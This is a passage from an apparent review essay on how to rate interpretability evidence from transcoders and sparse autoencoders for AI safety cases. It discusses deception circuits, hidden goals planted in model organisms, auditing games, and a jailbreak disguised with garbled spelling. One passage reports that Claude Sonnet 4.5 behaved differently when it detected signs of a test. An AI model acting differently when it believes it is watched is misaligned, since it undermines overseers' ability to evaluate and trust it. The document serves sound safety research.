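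They also want researchers to state the coverage of every result. In their hypothetical example, researchers find no deception circuit after examining 30% of a network's computations, and the circuit is in the other 70%. They would have the researchers report only that they found no such circuit among, say, the nodes and edges with the top 10% of attribution scores, not that none exists. Instead of rating the evidence down, the researchers keep their certainty high by making a smaller claim, and whoever writes the safety case has to justify going from that claim to the one the case needs.

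A stepped discount is attractive because it responds to evidence. It would lower a finding's rating less when the transcoder fits well than when it fits badly, which seems right, and it would give developers a reason to build better transcoders. The discount could range from zero for a finding that does well on all five dimensions to two or more levels for one supported only by reconstruction.

The steps are the weak point. Barez and colleagues concede that their thresholds may lack theoretical grounding and will need empirical calibration. They mention a proposal by Lan and colleagues for a shared platform where researchers could audit one another's claims, but describe such discussions as largely conceptual so far. Calibration would need a long record of checked findings, which interpretability doesn't yet have.

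### A different system

The most sweeping objection predates transcoders. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses fields such as criminal justice and healthcare, where people make decisions with models too complicated or too secret to understand. Researchers often train a second, simpler model to explain the first. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it were completely faithful, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which cases are wrong can't trust any of them.

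Her second argument is more damaging, because it applies even when the two models agree almost perfectly. They may still use different inputs. American courts use a proprietary tool called COMPAS to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the tool's scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, which most such tools use, so a linear model can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS never does. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through those correlations. She would rather call models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" than explanations.

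Rudin would in effect discount such evidence completely in high-stakes decisions. She recommends building models that people can read, and points out that three simple rules based on age and past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS. This remedy isn't yet available for language models, since nobody has built a fully readable one that rivals the leading systems. The 90% argument also seems too strong. Doctors use many tests that are wrong a tenth of the time, and GRADE exists because imperfect evidence is still worth something. Also, ProPublica's model only had to match final scores, while a transcoder must match the output of each MLP layer, which leaves less room for it to differ from the original network in how it reaches an answer.

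Šekrst and Geld make a more recent version of the objection by comparing a replacement model to a model organism in biology, such as a fruit fly studied to learn about other species. (AI safety researchers also use "model organism" for a network deliberately trained to misbehave.) In both cases the inference rests on similarity, an assumption they describe as "often questioned and seldom tested". If the replacement and the original always produce the same output in tests, comparing outputs can't distinguish their mechanisms, even if the replacement's readable parts correspond to nothing in the original.

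Their main target is a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a few phrases of English, and another copy turns the English back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for recovering the original activation, and on three Claude models the recovered versions captured about 60–80% of the variance. Šekrst and Geld imagine a state described as firing on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The second copy may need only the mention of those words to find the right activation. The part about softening bad news would then add nothing to the score, and a false account of the state's purpose could score just as well. So a high score shows that the description identifies the state, but not that it correctly explains what the state does.

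Šekrst and Geld accept that the Dallas experiment was a real test, because the original network gave the answer. But they think it only reduces the problem, since the feature the researchers manipulated still belonged to the transcoder. They add that such checks work best for explanations of ordinary behaviour, where people need them least, because researchers can steer the network or inspect its training data. For hidden goals, researchers know the answer only when they planted the goal themselves.

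On this view, a replacement model's good fit doesn't make a finding about mechanism any more certain, and successful interventions restore only part of the lost certainty. That suggests rating the finding down two levels at first, as GRADE does for animal studies, and reducing that to one if interventions succeed. Barez and colleagues are close to this position on negative findings. If researchers find no deception circuit in an approximating model, they can conclude only that they didn't find one in that model, which the survey calls "far from a useful guarantee in safety-critical scenarios".

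### The network's own neurons and weights

If the trouble comes from the replacement model, researchers could do without it. Ameisen and colleagues themselves say that researchers could still learn something useful by tracing circuits through MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. Most researchers have avoided this because they expected circuits made of neurons to be too large and muddled to interpret.

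Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons with SAE features put neurons at a disadvantage because they used the MLP's output, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. When they used the neurons' own activations from before that mixing, their circuits were about 100 times smaller. A better method of scoring each neuron's contribution then closed the remaining gap with SAE features.

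Their main test used sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the network must choose between "have" and "has". They measured how well a circuit $C$ does the job of the whole network $M$:

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms. For $m(C)$, the researchers set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation, and for $m(\varnothing)$ they did this to every neuron. If the difference were 4 for the whole network, 0 with every neuron averaged and 3.6 for the circuit, faithfulness would be 0.9. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, about 200 neurons were enough for a faithfulness close to 1.

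Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment, using a version of Llama instead of Claude and neurons instead of transcoder features. They found 257 high-scoring neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had reported. Steering five of the six groups changed the network's top answer, but steering the "state" group didn't. The result is encouraging for both transcoders and neurons, because two quite different methods gave similar pictures of how language models answer the question.

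Neuron circuits still involve some approximation. To score the neurons, Arora and colleagues froze the attention patterns and replaced the other nonlinear steps with linear ones, although they ran their final tests on the unmodified network. They used a language model to write the neuron descriptions, and they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

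Contribution scores can mislead even when they come from the network's own parts. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) traces contributions through attention heads and MLPs without training anything. In models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the scores predicted fairly well which components would do the most damage when removed (rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 within layers). But components in the first layer scored highly on every prompt, including prompts with the task removed, so they contribute a lot to the sum without being specific to the behaviour.

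Other researchers go further and take apart the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the reasoning behind this approach, called parameter decomposition. Training writes a network's mechanisms into its weights, so it is natural to look for them there. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix into many simple pieces and a remainder:

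$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each piece reads one direction of the incoming vector and writes one direction of the outgoing vector. For every input, a separately trained function estimates each piece's importance, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed).

Bushnaq and colleagues set a strict standard of mechanistic faithfulness. The network's output should stay the same whichever combination of the unneeded pieces someone removes, fully or partly. Testing only the removal of all of them at once isn't enough. If two pieces cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output, so both count as important under this standard.

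The stricter standard also rules out cheating with a lookup table. Someone could make up a separate piece for each training text, designed to give the right output on that text. Using one piece at a time, this decomposition would reproduce the network's outputs perfectly but reveal nothing about how the network works. It fails the stricter standard because adding back the pieces for other texts would spoil the output.

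Bushnaq and colleagues consider transcoders risky because they have wider layers than the original model and often different nonlinear units, so they can carry out computations that the original architecture couldn't. In parameter decomposition, every combination of pieces gives a set of weights that the original architecture could run.

So far the results fall short of the standard. Bushnaq and colleagues worked on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, over a hundred times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B. About 205 of roughly 10,000 active pieces mattered at each token. With only those pieces, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training. They also searched for the most harmful ways to remove the supposedly unneeded pieces, measuring the harm by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was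 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of these pieces matter a great deal. They don't think complete robustness is necessary, or even always desirable, but they can't yet say how much is enough.

Their comparison with transcoders is also mixed. When each method used its usual training objective, theirs kept more of the model's performance for a given number of active parts. When they matched the objectives, their method was no longer better in every comparison, though it held up better than transcoders on objectives it hadn't trained on.

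The computation needed to decompose a whole network is another obstacle. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, try to reduce it by recovering only the pieces that handle chosen inputs. They extracted the part of a four-block transformer that deals with CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, using about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition had taken. In a 12-block transformer, they removed and rewired memorised sequences with negligible side effects on other inputs.

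Findings made this way would need no discount for an approximating model if the decomposition were as faithful as its builders intend. But researchers can study a network directly and still explain it wrongly. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers explained the algorithm that neural networks learn for group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A second team argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third team then showed that both were incomplete.

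### Usefulness on real tasks

The remaining position is that fidelity is the wrong thing to measure. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The SAE-based detectors did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the network's activations. It had been plausible that SAE features would help, because a detector built on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

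*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* similarly found that SAEs occasionally beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent gain. SAEs also seemed promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, until the researchers got similar results without them. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concludes more generally that reconstruction error is a proxy, and that progress is unclear without "measurable improvement on a task that is useful in the real world".

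Neel Nanda and colleagues developed this attitude into a research programme they call pragmatic interpretability. As Barez and colleagues summarise it, researchers should choose tasks that they can study today and that bear on the safety of future systems, then use whatever method works best, whether or not it involves examining the network's internals. One example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when it detected signs of a test. Without needing a full account of the mechanism, researchers found a direction in the model's activations that they could use to suppress this awareness, and then evaluated the model again.

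On this view, a rater would ignore reconstruction error and ask whether the finding improves on the best simple method for the task. If it does, it counts as fairly direct evidence for that task. A high fidelity score doesn't make up for failing this test.

Results from 2026 are mixed. Barez and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which current interpretability tools gave no clear benefit to AI agents that investigate other models. But Šekrst and Geld report that, in an auditing game, an agent equipped with a natural language autoencoder found the root cause of bad behaviour planted in a model without access to the model's training data, which auditors using earlier tools such as SAEs had not managed. So a tool can pass a test of usefulness even though its training score can't show that its explanations are true.

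Judging by usefulness only works if someone knows the right answer. Researchers can label prompts as harmful or harmless, but they have no labelled examples of a deployed network's hidden goals. They usually get around this by training a network with a hidden goal and seeing whether auditors find it. But that network is itself a stand-in for the deployed one, which might represent a naturally arising goal quite differently. Another objection comes from proponents of full mechanistic understanding, such as Leo Gao, who argue that only a comprehensive account could rule out hidden failures, and that a tool that merely beats a linear probe doesn't provide one.

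### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions:

- What does the unexplained part of the network contain? If it is mostly noise, a stepped discount based on fidelity is reasonable. If it contains mechanisms that matter for safety, even a small unexplained share could be serious.
- Does matching activations mean matching mechanisms? A stepped discount assumes that the two at least tend to go together. Rudin, Šekrst and Geld, and Bushnaq and colleagues all deny that one guarantees the other.
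- What do interventions in the original network establish? Ameisen and colleagues rely on them to validate a graph, while Šekrst and Geld think that some of the problem remains because the features come from the transcoder.
- Does the discount depend on the claim? A test like the Dallas experiment may be enough to show that a network uses a certain step on one prompt, but not that it never deceives anyone.

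## What reconstruction error measures and what the unexplained part contains

Researchers have several ways to measure how much of a network's activity an approximating model leaves unexplained, and the same model can do well on one measure and badly on another. A rater can't tell from any of these measures whether the unexplained part is noise or something the network relies on.

### The size of the error

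Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for their largest CLT on the 18-layer model, and 21.7% for the largest one on Claude 3.5 Haiku. On average, 88 features were active per token in the first and 235 in the second. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, give a common formula for normalised error:

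$$\text{nMSE} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\|x - \hat{x}\|^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|x\|^2\right]}$$

Here $x$ is the true activation, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens. The formula uses squared lengths, so if the CLT figures come from it, a typical error vector is about a third as long as the true output in the 18-layer model ($\sqrt{0.115} \approx 0.34$) and nearly half as long in Haiku ($\sqrt{0.217} \approx 0.47$).

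The error also depends on the input. Der and colleagues trained one SAE on single-token activations and another on activations averaged over a conversation turn. The single-token SAE had an error of 16% on single tokens and 36% on turn averages. The turn-average SAE had an error of 10% on turn averages and 180% on single tokens, worse than the 100% error from always returning zero. This is an extreme mismatch, but milder ones arise whenever someone measures error on ordinary text and then makes a safety claim about unusual prompts.

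A third problem is that a few very large activations can dominate the average. In many language models, a handful of dimensions take enormous values at certain token positions, often regardless of what the text says. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these values can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this one direction well gets an excellent score, whatever it does with the rest. If the direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

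$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w \cdot \text{FVU}_{\text{direction}} + (1 - w) \cdot \text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

Suppose the dominant direction accounts for 99% of the variance ($w = 0.99$), and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly but misses 30% of the remaining variance. The total unexplained variance is then 0.01 × 30%, or 0.3%. Delisle and Tan's own SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, about 890 times the reported error.

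The distortion varies a lot between published SAEs. In Gemma Scope 2, a collection from Google, the error outside the dominant direction was typically 2.1 times the total error. In Qwen Scope it was 99 times the total, but the two were nearly equal once Delisle and Tan removed the most extreme 0.8% or so of activations, as Qwen Scope's developers had done in training. In three other collections, the two errors differed by 5% or less. The CLT figures may not have this problem, since all of these collections were SAEs. Still, a rater would want to know the error outside the dominant direction before relying on any total error figure.

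Even an accurate error figure doesn't show that the features are the right ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on real language models while holding some of the SAEs' weights at or near random values. These constrained SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for normal ones. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when SAEs were trained with little compute, their error seemed to have settled even though the feature directions from different training runs were hardly more alike than random ones. In principle, a transcoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly while using a different mechanism from the original model's.

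### The effect on the network's predictions

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how well the network predicts text with the reconstruction put in. This is more relevant than the size of the reconstruction error, because an error may have no effect on the network's predictions. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the network gives more probability to the token that comes next.

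The way researchers report the loss can make a reconstruction look better than it is. Some compare the loss under the reconstruction with the loss after setting the activations to zero, which ruins the network. Suppose the loss is 2 for the original network, 12 with zeros and 3 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction has then "recovered" 90% of the loss. But the network has become much worse, because a loss of 2 corresponds to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3 to choosing among about 20.

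Reconstruction error and loss can also rank approximating models differently, so a rater who looks only at reconstruction error may prefer the replacement that predicts text worse. *ReSAE (2026)* describes SAEs trained on what remains of the activations after removing a part that a linear function can predict. In Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, these SAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary SAEs, but the network predicted text better with them when the researchers replaced several layers at once.

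The replacement for the 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues drew the prompts at random from a public collection of text and kept only those where the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. This removed easy tokens, such as the second half of a common phrase, that almost any replacement would get right, so the match on unselected text would probably be higher. The test is still demanding because an error in any layer can spoil the output.

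A newer figure looks far better. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, studied how AI agents extract facts about a user, update them and use them to answer questions. They tested replacement models for four sizes of Qwen-3 and found that the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, agreed with the original on 98.7% of prompts. The other three agreed on 97.3% to 98.7%. The differences between the two tests make the figures impossible to compare:

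| | Ameisen and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 18-layer research model | Qwen-3 0.6B |
| Transcoders | Cross-layer, 10 million features in all | Per-layer, 163,840 features in each layer |
| Prompts | Random text on which the network was right but unsure | 150 prompts from three memory tasks |
| Reconstruction errors added back | No | Not stated |
| Same top token | 50% | 98.7% |

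The memory prompts stop partway through a structured answer, where the network has few sensible options. In one of the three tasks, it must choose between the commands to add, update, delete or do nothing. Mao and colleagues also did not specify whether they added the reconstruction errors back for this test, as they did in the local replacement models they used to trace circuits. If they added them back, near-perfect agreement would follow by construction. The 98.7% agreement is therefore weak evidence about how well the transcoders work on their own, and it doesn't show that per-layer transcoders are better than CLTs. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the two on the same prompts, CLTs matched the original more often.

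### Completeness and replacement scores

A local replacement model always gives the same output as the original, so neither loss nor next-token agreement can measure how good it is. Ameisen and colleagues instead calculate how much of the influence in an attribution graph comes from error nodes. They take the absolute value of every arrow's weight and rescale the weights of the arrows going into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the rescaled weights along it.

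The **replacement score** is the total strength of all paths that run from the input tokens to the output through features. The **completeness score** looks at each node separately. It takes the share of the node's input that does not come from error nodes, and averages these shares over the graph, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output:

$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t \,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

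Here $I_t$ is the influence of node $t$ on the output, and $e_t$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from error nodes. The sum runs over the features and the output, which has an influence of 1.

Take a graph with one feature. The output draws 0.8 of its input from the feature and 0.2 from an error node. The feature draws 0.7 from an input token and 0.3 from another error node. Only one path leads from the input token to the output, so the replacement score is

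$$0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$$

For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and an explained share of 0.8. The feature has a weight of 0.8, which is its influence on the output, and an explained share of 0.7:

$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.7}{1 + 0.8} = \frac{1.36}{1.8} \approx 0.76$$

The same graph has a replacement score of 0.56 and a completeness score of 0.76. The gap widens as paths get longer. If every node in a chain got 0.8 of its input from explained sources, completeness would stay at 0.8 at any length, while the replacement score would be 0.64 after two steps and 0.51 after three.

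For one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues give these scores:

| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and the per-layer transcoders have almost equal completeness scores but very different replacement scores. Path length probably explains most of this difference, since the per-layer transcoders seem to leave out about as much at each step as the CLT but need more steps. On a different prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Compounding 0.80 over 2.3 steps gives about 0.60, and compounding 0.78 over 3.7 steps gives about 0.40, which are close to the actual replacement scores.

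The score a rater should use depends on the finding. Completeness suits a finding about one link, such as "this feature drives that one". A finding that traces a behaviour back to the prompt needs a high replacement score, and by that measure even the CLT leaves 39% of the influence in this example unexplained.

Pruning lowers the scores further, since the influence of any removed node counts as error. For an acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 (their default setting) and 0.58 with 27. They did not score the simplified diagrams in the paper's main text, because these often leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features for "this is a math problem".

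Other tools may use the same names for different scores. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting (2025)* gives the definitions from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, where both scores count only the features that a user has grouped. A low score there may mean that the user grouped few features, even if the transcoder is good.

Both scores also omit anything the graph was not built to include. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that fires on tokens following "(b)". It didn't show how the network identified 1945 as correct, because that step happened in the attention patterns, which the method freezes. The graphs also leave out inactive features. For example, a familiar name suppresses Haiku's features for declining to answer,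 but a graph of active features can't show why those features were off. Neither omission adds an error node, so a graph could have a completeness close to 1 and still leave out a crucial step.

### Is the unexplained part noise?

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports an early finding by Gurnee that SAE reconstructions damaged a network's predictions more than random changes of the same size to its activations. Two later studies, one by Heimersheim and Mendel and one by Lee and Heimersheim, instead used changes in the direction of the difference between two real activations as the baseline. With this baseline, the excess damage disappeared.

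The later studies help explain the errors, but the errors remain a concern. A random direction is mostly unused by the network, so changing activations along it has little effect. But an SAE error does about as much damage as a change along a direction in which real activations differ, which is roughly what one would expect if the error contained information the network uses.

Engels and colleagues then examined the errors of published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear function to predict the error from the original activation, and tested it on activations not used for fitting. It predicted about half of the variation in the error vector, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The size of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of the variation explained. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly had large errors on the same tokens.

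The errors are therefore systematic, but this alone doesn't make them meaningful. A linear function could also predict them if the activations contained diffuse noise that the SAE always dropped. Engels and colleagues split the error into a linearly predictable part and the rest, and trained new SAEs on each. The SAE trained on the rest reconstructed it less well, and its features were harder to interpret. The researchers concluded that the predictable part probably contains more features that the original SAE had not yet learned.

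The rest may be harder to eliminate. In the middle layers, it stayed about the same size as SAEs grew wider with the number of active features held fixed, so widening SAEs alone may never remove it. Each part of the error, including this one, raised the network's loss in proportion to its size.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models? (2026)* offers a mathematical reason for systematic errors. It considers an activation with one strong component, called the cue, and a remainder spread evenly over $k - 1$ other directions. The SAE has one feature for each direction and can use only $K$ of them at a time. It keeps the cue as long as the cue is larger than the $K$-th largest of the other components. But of the remainder, it can recover at most a fraction of about

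$$\frac{K \log k}{k}$$

With 64 active features and 4,096 directions, that is around 13%, leaving aside constant factors. Real activations are less tidy, and real SAEs have many more features than directions, but the theorem still describes a plausible bias. If a network represented a keyword along one direction and a plan as many weak components, an SAE would capture the keyword and leave most of the plan in the error.

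The evidence is against treating the unexplained part as noise, at least for SAEs. It is less clear how far this applies to transcoders, which approximate a computation instead of a representation. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the part their transcoders leave unexplained, which they call "dark matter", partly to dictionaries too small to have a feature for every concept the network represents. If that is right, their error nodes contain at least some meaningful information too.

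### Rare computations and small averages

A safety claim often concerns something that the network does rarely. Suppose a transcoder has an error of 11.5% on ordinary tokens, but one token in 10,000 triggers a special mechanism, and there the transcoder misses everything. If all tokens count equally, the average error becomes

$$11.5\% + \frac{100\% - 11.5\%}{10{,}000} \approx 11.509\%$$

If a replacement model omitted a rare mechanism, nobody would notice the difference in its reconstruction error. Training is also unlikely to correct the omission, because a feature for that mechanism would barely reduce the loss, and the same feature could reduce it more by representing a common pattern.

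Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. The most common features were active in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all of the recovered features were common ones. The test was hard, with 32 features for every dimension, and the best CLTs have a lower error than these SAEs did. Even so, these SAEs explained most of the variance while missing most of the features.

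In the clearest real example, Ameisen and colleagues traced a network's response to a jailbreak attempt that disguised a request for malicious software with garbled spelling. The network refused, and features related to refusal were active where its answer began. But almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had activated those features. Ameisen and colleagues did not find this surprising, because the prompt was so unlike typical text that the CLT was likely to reconstruct it badly.

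This is a serious limitation for safety work. To rely on the refusal, a developer would need to know whether the network recognised the request as harmful or only reacted to the odd spelling, since the latter would not protect against a harmful request disguised without odd spelling. Attackers look for unusual inputs, where an approximating model is least reliable, so its average error on ordinary text is a poor guide to its error on those inputs.

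A small error can also change the outcome on a single prompt. Suppose a refusal feature fires if its total input is above zero. Other features add 4.5 and subtract 5, and an error node adds 0.8, so the total is 0.3 and the feature fires. Without the error node, the total would be −0.5 and the feature would not fire. The error node supplies only 0.8 of the 10.3 units of influence, about 8%, so it would barely lower the completeness score. Cases this close to the threshold may well be common in safety training, which often teaches a network to weigh being helpful against avoiding harm.

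### What this implies for a rating

In GRADE's terms, reconstruction error is more like indirectness than imprecision. Imprecision shrinks as reviewers include more patients, because chance errors cancel out. SAE errors recur on the same kinds of text, so tracing another hundred prompts of the same kind would not average them out.

High error on the relevant inputs is a good reason to rate down, but low average error does not justify leaving the rating alone, because the average may be low because of one dominant direction, common features or easy prompts. Before giving much credit for fidelity, a rater should ask for the error on inputs like those in the safety claim, and for the completeness and replacement scores of each graph after pruning.

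A finding about a particular step need not be rated down for the unexplained part if error nodes contribute little to that step and the step would still occur without them. A finding that some mechanism is absent should be rated down at least one level even when the scores are good, because the mechanism could be in the part that the approximating model left out. When error nodes dominate, as they did on the garbled request, rating down by two levels is not enough. The graph provides no evidence about what caused the refusal, so there is no finding to rate.

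## Whether matching activations means matching mechanisms

A transcoder with no reconstruction error would remove the error nodes from every attribution graph, but it could still compute the right activations by different steps than the network uses. Bushnaq and colleagues call good reconstruction a "necessary (though not sufficient)" condition for mechanistic faithfulness. Researchers have used two small networks that they understand completely to show why it is not sufficient.

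### A memorised data point

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a one-layer network that takes the absolute value of each number in its input, with two neurons per number:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each input number is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. The first neuron handles positive numbers, the second handles negative ones, and each number affects only its own output. A transcoder trained on such inputs with a sparsity penalty recovers these neurons almost exactly.

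Olah then changed only the transcoder's training data. In 5% of cases the input was now the same vector, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. The network does nothing special with this vector, but the transcoder learned an extra feature for it, which adds the following to the output:

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda \, p \cdot x - b)$$

Here $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned constants. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. When the input is $p$, the product $p \cdot x$ is 3, so the feature's activation is 1 and the feature writes (1, 1, 1, 0, …), which is exactly right. The network's own method would need three active features, so the sparsity penalty favours the memorised answer. On most other inputs, $p \cdot x$ is below 2 and the feature is off. The ordinary features for the first three numbers also shifted during training and no longer respond to $p$.

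The two methods come apart when the input changes slightly. If the first number rises from 1 to 1.1, the first three numbers of the network's output become (1.1, 1, 1), but the transcoder's become (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). The Jacobian is a matrix that records such responses. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. At $p$, the Jacobians for the first three numbers are

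$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The reconstruction error at this point is zero, yet six of the nine entries are wrong. Someone reading the transcoder would conclude that the network detects a familiar combination of numbers, when it processes each number separately.

Features like this need both repeated training data and pressure towards sparsity, and Olah found that their strength depended on the product of the two. Transcoders for language models have both, since ordinary text contains many repeated passages. Networks also memorise some of those passages, and a transcoder feature for a memorised passage would be accurate. The transcoder alone doesn't show whether the network has memorised the passage.

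### Two steps reconstructed as one

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The inputs are +1 for true and −1 for false, and the first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

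If a is true and b is false, $e$ is ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and $f$ is ReLU(−3) = 0. If a and b are equal, both neurons are 0. So $e + f$ is 1 exactly when a XOR b is true, and $g + h$ does the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, which reads only these four values:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

It is 1 when both XORs are true and 0 otherwise.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features in each layer. It reconstructed the output of both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features and none from the second layer. Four of the eight each respond to one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and write the intermediate values and the final answer together. The other four respond when one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding values. The CLT had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table.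 Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed everything perfectly, but their second-layer features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does.

When a and c are true and b and d are false, $e$, $g$ and $i$ are all 1. If $e$ is erased between the layers, the network computes $i$ = ReLU(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 0. In the CLT's version, first-layer features write $i$ directly, so erasing $e$ does not change $i$. An attribution graph would show arrows from the inputs to the answer and none from the intermediate step.

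### Why training favours the shortcut

The usual sparsity loss barely penalises the shortcut because it measures the length of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one vector, not the length of each separately. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. The joined vector has length $\sqrt{1 + 1 + 1 + 1} = 2$, whereas four separate features, each writing to one layer, have a total length of 4. The tanh in the loss levels off at 1, so the penalties become about 1 and 4. Once an early feature is active, having it also write the result of a later step adds almost nothing to the loss, while using a separate feature for that step adds a full unit. CLTs that keep only the largest activations have no decoder penalty.

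One objection is that imitating a deep computation in a single step usually takes many more features. A lookup table for $n$ yes-or-no inputs can need up to $2^n$ entries, and the toy network had only 16 possible inputs. Lange and colleagues accept that such tables may be infeasible for harder problems. However, the loss depends on how many features are active at a time, so a huge table adds little to it if only a few entries are ever active at once.

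Transcoders seem to build such tables in practice. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues describe features for individual sums, such as adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, as entries in a lookup table. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically and add them with simple transformations. The table gives correct answers, but Lindsey and colleagues think it misses key structure in the model.

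### Evidence from language models

If the bias towards shortcuts is general, CLT features should be concentrated in early layers. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on GPT-2 small, and its first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained in a similar way had about the same number in every layer. They also traced several dozen prompts through Gemma-2-2B with existing transcoders. Nearly all the influence on the output came from features in the first two layers when they used the CLT, but it built up steadily over the whole network when they used per-layer transcoders.

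This evidence is only suggestive. CLTs are supposed to represent a repeated signal once, in the layer where it first appears, so even a faithful CLT would have more active features in early layers. Lange and colleagues admit that a feature that really persists from layer 0 to layer 10 can look identical to a shortcut past layers 1 to 9. The pattern is also weaker in a larger model. In the CLT that *Cross-Layer TopK* describes for Qwen3-8B, the number of active features peaks at 14.4 in layer 16, because the middle layers are the hardest to reconstruct. But layer 3 has 13.8, far more than its low error would lead us to expect, and the last layer has only 0.9.

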